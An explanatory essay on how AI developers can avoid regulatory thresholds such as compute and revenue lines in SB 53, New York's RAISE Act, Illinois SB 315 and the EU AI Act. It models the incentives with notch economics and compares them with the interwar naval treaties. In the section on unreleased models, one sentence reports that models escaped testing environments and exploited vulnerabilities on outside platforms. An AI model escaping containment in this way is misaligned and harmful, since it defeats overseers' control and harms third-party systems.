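# How Thresholds for Regulated AI Systems Can Be Evaded by Moving Development

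## What thresholds regulate and how activity can move around them

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers an AI model trained using slightly more than 10^26 arithmetic operations but not an equally capable one trained using slightly fewer.

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is one of several recent laws that apply only above a threshold, a stated value that separates what a rule covers from what it doesn't. Thresholds are also common outside AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the example of US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. They also concede that thresholds are imperfect. Most risks rise gradually while a legal line is sharp, and a legislature can only base that line on something measurable,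 which serves as a proxy (a stand-in) for the risk. Where the proxy does not match the risk, risky activity can continue outside the rule. Displacement is the general name for activity moving to a form, place or party that the rule does not cover.

How easily developers can evade a threshold by moving development depends on what the law counts. Most AI laws with a threshold count some part of the work of training a model.

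### Training, inference and the FLOP

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set these weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve similar predictions. Post-training adjusts the weights further using narrower material. The developer may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced a high score. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions, which is called inference. Inference also uses compute, and reasoning models use a lot of it because they work through a problem at length before answering.

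One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers with decimal points (SB 53 also counts operations on whole numbers). A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice because they sometimes run slower.

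Legislators chose training compute largely because developers have to budget for a training run and so can estimate its compute before the model exists. Test results are available only once the model has been trained, and the number of users is known only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a developer to handle training data well if the developer learns only after deployment that the law applied. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is objective, that others can verify it afterwards, and that runs that reach the threshold cost millions of dollars, so the threshold does not cover universities and small firms.

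The objection to compute thresholds is that compute tracks danger only loosely. Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different media use very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability, and that the amount used in training does not show how widely people will use the model. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it.

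The two camps are closer than they sound, because defenders of compute mostly defend it as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, calls it the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but also says that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. The remaining disagreement is over whether a law may rely on compute alone. Bommasani and colleagues advised California in June 2025 against doing so, and also against using ordinary measures of company size. Three months later the state enacted a law that defines its frontier models by compute and its "large" developers by revenue.

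### Four triggers

A trigger is the property that a threshold measures. Four kinds matter for what follows: platform, compute, capability and organisation.

A platform trigger picks out a type of object. The naval treaties between the two world wars, for example, limited battleships as a class. AI laws contain platform triggers too. SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures would probably not be covered, however much compute its developer used.

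The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a compute trigger, so applying it requires only a count of operations and no judgement about what the model is for.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests. Toy safety law works in a similar way. A laboratory measures the lead in a toy, and the legal limit is 100 parts per million however the toy was made. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can decide case by case to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A US executive order of June 2026 also starts from capability.

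An organisation trigger applies to the developer. SB 53's heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and have frontier statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This is attractive where displacement is a concern, because a firm that shifts work from one model to another, or from training to inference, is still the same firm. Bommasani and colleagues object that small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed, while a size test can cover a large company from another industry that is only trying AI out.

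Statutes combine triggers in different ways. The heavier duties under SB 53 require a foundation model, more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million, so a developer that misses any one of these conditions is exempt from them. The EU conditions work more like alternatives. A model below the compute threshold can still be covered through designation, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include the size of the data set, test results, energy use and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that fall outside the numerical criteria. This makes the European definition harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether its model is covered.

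### The lines in law

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, now have frontier statutes with nearly identical definitions. New York's RAISE Act originally had a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models (models that learn from the outputs of another, usually larger, model), but amendments of March 2026 removed both, according to Maldonado. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that annual revenue replaced compute as the test of a "large" developer. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first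 US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Instrument | Line | What follows above the line | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues |
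| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | In force | Maldonado |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Published July 2025 | The guidelines themselves |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Release reports and incident reports; for large developers also a published safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use | Signed September 2025, in force | California Legislature |
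| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and annual audits for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly, Davis Wright Tremaine |

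The European and state thresholds differ in legal effect. Crossing 10^25 in Europe creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In the three states, a model that crosses 10^26 is covered even if its developer can show that it is harmless.

None of this is very settled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies such policies should cover among California's open choices. On 18 November 2026, the governor's advisers also recommended much stronger rules, with mandatory outside testing and a state power to order shutdowns, but these are not law (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

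### Five routes around a line

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stay just below it. All the duties of a frontier developer begin at 10^26, so a developer near that figure has a reason to stop short. The revenue threshold creates the same incentive, but it is based on the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue grew from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it did nothing to limit its revenue.

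A developer can also **move work into a stage that the law does not count**. The California Legislature anticipated one version of this. Its count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a shift from pre-training to post-training gains nothing. Inference is not on the list, though, and much of the compute behind a reasoning model goes into answering each query. Distillation raises a similar problem. Maldonado groups it with several techniques that yield smaller models with much of a larger model's behaviour, at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 does not mention the larger model's compute, and New York dropped its language on distilled models when it fell in line with California. (The detailed counting rules are a subject of their own.)

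**Dividing the work** among several parties or training runs can keep each one under a threshold that the whole effort would cross. Splitting up a training effort to avoid a reporting threshold is called compute structuring. New York and Illinois address its simplest form by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53's own definitions have no such entry, and they combine the revenue of affiliated companies but include no rule for combining their compute. Work can also be divided along the supply chain without any intent to evade. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under the New York law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. Regulating every app maker as a frontier lab would be strange, but the exclusion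 also means that building a much more capable system around a bought-in model does not by itself give a company frontier duties.

**Moving to another jurisdiction** does little to help a developer avoid regulation if it still wants customers in the place it left. The New York law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that moved its data centre to Texas would remain covered for as long as it served New Yorkers. To avoid the law, it would have to give up the New York market or do its work in secret. Differences between jurisdictions also affect developers that don't move. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in any of the three states.

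The last route is **keeping a model unreleased**. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no such report. A person still becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a frontier model, even if it is never released, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Smaller developers don't have to send these summaries, and for an unreleased model they owe little beyond incident reports and whistleblower protections. Unreleased models can still cause harm. Random Length News mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited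 vulnerabilities on outside platforms, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of an evaluation rather than a product.

### Evasion, redesign and drift

Any of these routes can come about in three quite different ways, and it is a mistake to call all of them evasion.

Unlawful evasion occurs when a rule applies to a developer and the developer hides that fact or ignores the rule. A laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, releases it and publishes nothing has broken SB 53. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but the penalty clause does not mention smaller ones. Such evasion may be hard to detect where companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that worked this way, and warn that such a design can end in widespread "null compliance".

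Lawful redesign is a change of plan that takes the developer out of the regulation's scope. A laboratory that limits its training run to 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below the threshold has broken no law. Whether this is a problem depends on how well training compute predicts a model's danger. The threshold has done some good if the smaller run produces a less dangerous model, but if the laboratory recovers the same capability through distillation or extra inference, the public loses the safety report without getting a safer model.

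Technical drift happens without anyone trying to avoid regulation. As methods improve and prices fall, models end up on a different side of a threshold than its drafters intended. Better algorithms let capable models fall below 10^26 operations, while cheaper hardware lifts ordinary ones above it. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Dollar thresholds drift too. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered an original model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, reports a projection that the price of a training run at the compute threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. On those figures,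 falling prices alone would have taken such runs out of the bill's coverage within a few years.

The three can look the same from outside, because a single figure near a line can't settle what a developer intended. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* also reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, which Bommasani and colleagues listed among the frontier models of March 2025, on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The figure is consistent with deliberately staying below the line, but the article offers it as evidence of falling costs, and the dates favour that reading. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and California did not adopt its own line until September, so a model released in between had no American 10^26 rule to avoid. The order was probably still in force during part of the training, which leaves some room for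 doubt.

Evasion, redesign and drift also need different remedies. Evasion calls for inspection and penalties, redesign calls for a better definition, and drift calls for someone with the power to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51(3) lists gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency as grounds for doing so. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes to the threshold, which the Legislature would have to pass.

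## Why a sharp legal line changes behaviour

A developer whose training run goes slightly over 10^26 operations takes on all the duties of a frontier developer at once. Economists call this a notch, meaning a point where one more unit of something, such as income or compute, adds a whole new cost. A kink is milder because only the rate on further units changes, so someone who goes slightly over pays slightly more.

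Much of the theory comes from research on tax. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied Pakistan's income tax, which charged a single rate on a person's whole income and raised that rate at each bracket. Someone who earned slightly more than a cutoff therefore kept less money than someone who earned exactly the cutoff. Kleven and Waseem call this range above the cutoff strictly dominated, because nobody who understood the schedule should choose to work more and have less to spend. Some people who would otherwise earn more than this range should also drop to the cutoff, up to a marginal person who is indifferent between dropping and staying above it. The model therefore predicts a cluster of taxpayers at the cutoff and a gap just above it.

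### Who cuts back

The same reasoning applies to compute. Let C be the training compute that the law counts and p the price of one operation. Suppose the developer earns a ln C from the finished model, where ln is the natural logarithm and the constant a reflects how valuable compute is to this developer. Every doubling of compute then adds the same amount of value, so each extra operation is worth less than the one before. The developer's surplus is a ln C − pC, which is largest when the value of the next operation, a/C, equals the price p. The developer therefore prefers to use C* = a/p.

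Now suppose that a law imposes a fixed compliance cost F on any run above a threshold T, and that C* is above T. The developer can pay F and train as planned, or it can stop at T. Stopping loses a ln(C*/T) in value and saves p(C* − T) in compute. Since a equals pC*, the net sacrifice is:

pC*[ln(C*/T) − 1 + T/C*]

The developer cuts back if this is less than F.

A hypothetical developer's preferred run costs $100 million. Cutting back to the threshold would cost the developer about $1.6 million if the run is 1.2 times the threshold, about $19 million if it is twice the threshold, and about $140 million if it is ten times the threshold. The first figure is small because the last operations in the plan were barely worth buying. For small cuts, the loss as a share of the budget is roughly half the square of the fraction cut.

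A compliance cost of $1 million would therefore move this developer only if its plan were within about 16% of the line. A cost of $10 million would move it from as far as 62% above, and runs between T and 1.62T would disappear. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. At that cost, only developers within about 10% of the line would move. However, F should include not only paperwork but also delay, disclosure to competitors and legal exposure, which are probably the larger part for a frontier laboratory.

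Cheaper compute widens the range of developers who would scale down to the line. Because the law fixes T, the same sacrifice can be written as pT[x ln x − x + 1], where x is C*/T, so for any given x it shrinks as the price p falls. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reported a projection of compute prices. At its 2024 price, an F of $10 million would draw down developers whose C* is up to 38% above the line. At its 2029 price, the same F would draw down developers up to about 90% above the line.

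Kleven and Waseem found clear bunching below the Pakistani cutoffs, but about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of self-employed people in the dominated ranges stayed there. Inattention and misunderstanding seem to explain much of this, since people with more experience filing taxes were less likely to stay. Frontier developers are few and can afford lawyers, so they should overlook a notch less often than these taxpayers did, but they may still find it hard to change a training run already under way.

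*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) finds a similar pattern when a regulation exempts firms below a certain output. In the case Kaplow finds most interesting, the most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply, firms in the middle cluster at it, and the least productive would be below it anyway. He also shows that this clustering need not be bad, and that the incentive to shrink can even be too weak. A firm that shrinks to become exempt causes more harm per unit because it no longer complies, but it also produces fewer units, and those units would have caused some harm even under regulation.

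### When a substitute is cheap

All of this assumes that the developer can get value only from the compute the law counts. If it can get some of the same capability in another way, the calculation changes, most of all for developers far above the line.

Suppose an uncounted input has the same effect as training compute but costs m times as much. The developer can stop its counted run at T and make up part of the difference with the substitute. If C*/T is at least m, it will choose a total of C*/m, and its sacrifice falls to pC*[ln m − (m − 1)T/C*]. The preferred budget in the table is still $100 million.

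| Preferred compute, as a multiple of T | Sacrifice with no substitute | Substitute costs 20% more | Substitute costs 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| 2 | $19 million | $8.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 10 | $140 million | $16 million | $4.4 million |

A sharp legal line mostly changes the behaviour of developers near it, unless a developer has a cheap substitute for whatever the law counts. A $10 million compliance cost has no effect on a developer that wants ten times the threshold and has no substitute. If a substitute costs only 5% more, the same developer avoids the rule and still gets about 95% of the effective compute it wanted.

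Such substitutes are common in tax history. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) treats a legal line as a notch, where a small change in a product's characteristics causes a jump in its tax, and gives examples of products that manufacturers redesigned to be taxed less. The United States taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, so manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, which led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. In Chile, where cars carried a much higher tax than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market.

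The arrow is easy to regulate because the manufacturer shortens it by only a tenth of an inch, and a lower limit would cover the new arrow. The Indonesian motorcycle is harder, because the buyer wanted to carry passengers and the tax depended on whether the vehicle was a car. Training compute could resemble either case. A laboratory that trims its training run by 2% is like the arrow manufacturer, while one that gets the same capability through distillation or longer inference is closer to the motorcycle maker. How far those techniques can replace counted compute is a technical question, and it matters more than anything else in the model.

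### Moving abroad

Suppose a second jurisdiction has no such rule, and let M be the cost of moving a training run there. If the first jurisdiction's law applies to training on its territory, the developer can comply at cost F, cut back at the sacrifice worked out above, or move at cost M, and it picks the cheapest option. If F is $10 million, M is $6 million and the developer has no substitute at home, a developer with a $100 million budget cuts back when its planned run is 1.2 times the threshold, and moves when the run is two or ten times the threshold. The cost of moving doesn't grow with the run's distance above the threshold, because the developer keeps its full run. The largest developers, which would otherwise find it hardest to escape a compute threshold, have the most to gain from moving.

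A rule tied to market access covers any developer that sells in the jurisdiction, wherever it trained the model. Moving costs the developer M and it still owes F, so the rule gives it no reason to move. To avoid the rule, it would have to give up the market, as under the New York law, and a developer that earns $50 million there won't do that to save $10 million. A small jurisdiction has less leverage because its market may be worth less than F to some developers. It also needs a practical way to fine a foreign seller or stop its sales.

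The EU AI Act mostly takes the market approach. It covers systems placed on the market or put into service in the EU, and also foreign systems whose output is used there. According to one of its recitals, this reach is meant to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues still see possible gaps. A company could run a system abroad, give the output to someone there, and argue that only that person's decision reached the EU. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer might therefore have a reason to move its training abroad, even though the Act would still cover its model. Yew and colleagues present these gaps as hypotheses and say that little avoidance of the Act has been documented so far.

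Taxes on the physical inputs to computing are more exposed to relocation. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on electricity or water use may lead AI companies to seek the jurisdiction with the lowest rate, including by moving computation offshore.

The usual measure of this problem is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the rule ÷ reduction at home caused by the rule

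If a law reduces training at home by 100 units and training abroad rises by 60 units as a result, the leakage rate is 60% and training worldwide falls by 40 units. Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the law, so they are hard to estimate, and counting new data centres abroad is not enough. Leakage can also happen without anyone moving, if a regulated developer cuts back and its customers switch to a foreign competitor that expands to serve them. A market-access rule limits this second kind of leakage only within its own market, because the foreign competitor would have to comply to sell there but not elsewhere.

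A leakage rate measured in operations can understate the damage. Kaplow's model assumes that unregulated output does more harm per unit than regulated output, which seems fair for AI training too if the safety rules work at all. If each of the 60 units abroad is twice as risky as a unit at home, the law has removed 100 units of risk and added 120.

### How a proxy loses its link to the target

Training compute became a trigger because it correlated with capability. That correlation held while cost was developers' only reason to use less compute. A threshold gives them another reason, and the developers who respond are those best able to gain capability in other ways. An unusual number of the models just below the line will then be more capable than their compute suggests, so past data overstate how well the threshold will separate models by capability once it is law.

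Moving AI development to evade a regulatory threshold is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) adds that legal rules differ from ordinary performance scores because they draw a line, and firms can watch each other and copy the most profitable way of staying inside it.

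Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens even when the measure is accurate. They model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker cares about total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, so a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Even a test that measured basic skills accurately could have this effect. In the model, the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

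A developer above a threshold can try to make its model less dangerous, which is hard to measure, or lower the number of counted operations, which is easier to measure. A compute threshold rewards only the reduction in operations. Calling this a reward is a loose analogy, since the legislature only wants to find the models worth watching and is not paying anyone to use less compute. But the exemption is valuable, so a developer will treat it as a reward whatever the legislature intended.

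Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. One is to weaken the reward for staying below the line, for example by giving developers just below it most of the same duties as those above it. The other is to make the competing activity less attractive, as the employer in their analysis does by forbidding or restricting outside work when it can't measure the main job well. A legislature could count substitutes such as distillation towards the threshold, so that switching to them from training would no longer take a model out of the law. Each substitute would need its own measurement, which could have the same problem.

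### Rules, standards and sliding scales

A legislature could also use a standard instead of a numerical threshold. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two kinds of law by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with "no more than 10^26 operations without a safety report". A standard, such as "take reasonable care with dangerous models", gets much of its content afterwards, when a regulator or court applies it to what someone did. A rule lets the government work out the right level of care once, instead of leaving every developer to work it out for itself.

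In the compute example, a standard replaces the sudden cost F with a chance of coverage that rises as a model becomes more dangerous. With no obvious line to stay under, a developer gains little from a redesign that changes the compute count but not the danger. However, the developer may not know before training whether the law covers its model. A cautious developer may therefore do more than the law requires, while a bold one may gamble that nobody will challenge it. The regulator also has to prove the danger case by case against a company that knows the model much better.

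He's paper tests part of this in a simulation of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from doing more than the law requires to open violation. Making the rule clearer and machine-readable raised the share of firms just inside the line from 36.7% to 41.1% and the index of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Regular updates to the rule reduced harm to 0.194 but hardly changed the share of firms near the line. A design that added partly random audits and a check on actual harm reduced that share to 38.0% and harm to 0.177, with most of the gain coming from the check on harm. Because He chose the costs and made strategies near the line cheap, these results are not evidence about real companies. They show that clearer rules can plausibly produce more gaming, and that moving a line from time to time may not be enough to prevent it.

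The EU combines a rule with a standard by backing its compute line with a power to designate models below it. A sliding scale is another compromise. The legal scholars Edward Fox and Jacob Goldin compare sharp lines in tax law with schemes where a small change in circumstances brings a small change in treatment (abstract reproduced in Caron 2019, *Fox & Goldin*). Kleven and Waseem have some evidence that such gradual schemes help. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a second tax schedule in 2008 that turned each notch into two kinks, the bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. An AI law could likewise make audits deeper as compute rises, but some duties are harder to scale, since a company either reports an incident or doesn't. Gillitzer and colleagues show that when a government has only a few tax rates to work with, sharp lines are generally part of the best system available, so a notch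 is not always a drafting mistake.

### Six conditions for a definition to hold

Six conditions follow from this analysis, and regulators can check each against evidence. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. Heavy fines, for instance, do not stop developers from switching to a lawful substitute.

1. Substitutes for the counted input are costly. The test is what a developer would have to spend on uncounted inputs to match a covered model. In the example, a $10 million compliance cost fails to move a developer at ten times the threshold only if the substitute costs at least 12% more than counted compute.

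2. The proxy tracks the risk. Evaluators should test models from both sides of the line after the law takes effect, because the relationship before it may not last. If those just below are as dangerous as those well above, the proxy has failed.

3. Measurement error is small beside the gap that matters. If two defensible counts of the same run can differ by 20%, a developer at 1.2 times the threshold can get under it by choosing the lower count, and saves itself even the $1.6 million sacrifice. The same error hardly matters if the law only needs to separate models that are ten times apart.

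4. Scope follows markets or effects. Suppose a developer moved its data centres, staff and registered office abroad but kept its customers. No duty should fall away. For models that a company never sells, scope has to follow the harm they could do, since there is no market to attach to.

5. Updating keeps pace with technology. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a line that stood still for three years would end up eight times too high. The comparison to make is between that rate, whatever it turns out to be, and the time a legislature or agency needs to change the number.

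6. Detection and penalty outweigh the gain. The chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, has to exceed what a developer saves by breaking the law. Kleven and Waseem point to earlier research in which tax evasion was high wherever detection was unlikely, even where people generally believed in paying. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a $10 million compliance cost for a single violation, even with certain detection, unless the damage to the company's reputation made up the difference.

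## What states built when treaties limited a class of weapon

Arms control treaties set sharp limits long before AI laws did, and historians know a good deal about what states built on either side of those limits. It is easy to attribute too much to the treaties, because a navy that built right up to a limit may have wanted a ship of that size anyway. Dates help, because a treaty can't have caused a weapon that was already in development when the parties signed. Design details also help, because some features make little military sense except as a way to stay within a limit.

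### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was mainly about battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building them faster than they wanted to pay for. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) describes saving money as at least as strong a motive for naval treaties as the wish for peace.

The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), caps the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches. Countries could build as many ships as they liked within both limits, including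 cruisers, the medium-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Britain had refused to limit its cruisers once France refused to limit its submarines.

The Washington Naval Treaty worked for the ships it counted. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) says that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, but that competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. According to the publisher's summary of Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used these types to make up for having fewer capital ships.

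The new cruisers clustered at the treaty limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931), navies felt they needed these ships because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. The article questions whether they were worth the money, since they were too weak to fight in a line of battleships and slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to catch. Because of them, carriers also needed protection from 8-inch guns and destroyers had to be larger. The article argues that the treaty, which was meant to save money, raised spending across the fleet.

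Without the treaty, the United States would probably still have built large cruisers, but other navies would probably have built more small ones. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity, says that by then the US Navy had spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and thought nothing smaller worth building for the Pacific. Britain's Hawkins class, with 7.5-inch guns, was already a model for large long-range cruisers. The negotiators therefore set the limit to fit a ship that one of the main parties already wanted. In Europe, however, the 1931 article describes a trend towards fast, light cruisers with 6-inch guns, and says the experience of the First World War did not justify anything bigger. Japan's Furutaka class, planned before the treaty, was meant to be about 7,000 tons, while the Myōkō class that followed was designed for the full 10,000. *Treaty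 Cruiser* similarly says that the limit became a lower bound as well as an upper one.

Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage cap, but the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the Ryūjō to be smaller than that so that she would not count toward the cap. In 1930, before she was finished, a second treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size. The 1922 treaty also let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, names the American pair as Lexington and Saratoga. The US Navy rated each at 33,000 tons but built them about 3,000 tons heavier, relying on a clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack when a country rebuilt an existing ship.

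The treaty also had to define how to measure a ship's tonnage. According to Naval Gazing, the obvious method was to weigh a ship with some fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the United States objected. The treaty instead used a "standard" condition that included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. This suited the US Navy, which had to cross the Pacific with few bases on the way, because the fuel for a long voyage did not count against its limits.

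### A second line, drawn by gun size

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 split cruisers into two groups according to their guns, in an attempt to close the cruiser gap. The table gives the limits from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
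| Cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The limits on the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns held while the treaty lasted. But a cruiser with smaller guns could still displace up to 10,000 tons, and Japan soon laid down the Mogami class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed on such ships. The United States answered with the Brooklyn class. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Brooklyn III (CL-40)* lists fifteen 6-inch guns in five turrets, the same layout as the Japanese ships, on 9,700 tons. Britain followed with the Town class. IET EngX, an engineering site, describes all three navies as trying to get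 around the limits on heavy cruisers by building light cruisers of similar size and fighting power.

The smaller gun was a good substitute, and naval officers could have known this in advance. The 1931 article had already calculated that a 6-inch cruiser could fire two or three times as many shells per minute as an 8-inch cruiser with the same number of guns. At ranges where its shells could penetrate armour, the smaller ship would do more damage, so the 8-inch cruiser would have to stay out of that range.

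The evidence that the treaty shaped the design is much stronger for these ships than for the 8-inch cruiser. Without the treaty, a navy would have had little reason to put so many medium guns on so large a hull, and after Japan left the treaty system, it replaced the Mogami class's fifteen guns with ten 8-inch ones. The American ships are slightly different because the United States built them in response to the Mogami class.

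The treaty let each country fit landing decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without those ships counting as aircraft carriers. The US Navy considered another hybrid, a cruiser with eight 6-inch guns and a flight deck. The 1931 article called it the best all-round cruiser yet conceived, at least in theory, but it never went to sea.

### Under 600 tons

The London treaty exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less. It also exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons, but only if they carried no torpedoes, had no more than four guns above 3 inches and none above 6.1 inches, and were designed for no more than 20 knots. The treaty set no such conditions for the smaller ships, presumably because the negotiators thought ships that small could not do much harm.

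Japan had planned a class of 1,000-ton destroyers. According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the navy cancelled them because of the cap on total tonnage and instead ordered Chidori-class torpedo boats, which were small enough to be exempt. It wanted these boats to do a small destroyer's job in coastal waters, with three 12.7 cm guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. The designers saved weight with light alloys and welding, but used the same type of turret for the main guns as on a destroyer.

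The first boat, Chidori, turned out 30 tons heavier than planned, with a centre of gravity 30 cm higher. On trials in autumn 1933 she rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the navy stopped the test. The shipyard then added bulges to the sides of the hull, which seemed to fix the problem. Tomozuru, the third boat, was given the same bulges and entered service in February 1934. On 12 March she capsized in rough weather on the way back from a night exercise, killing 100 men. She had her torpedoes aboard but little of the fuel and water that would have steadied her.

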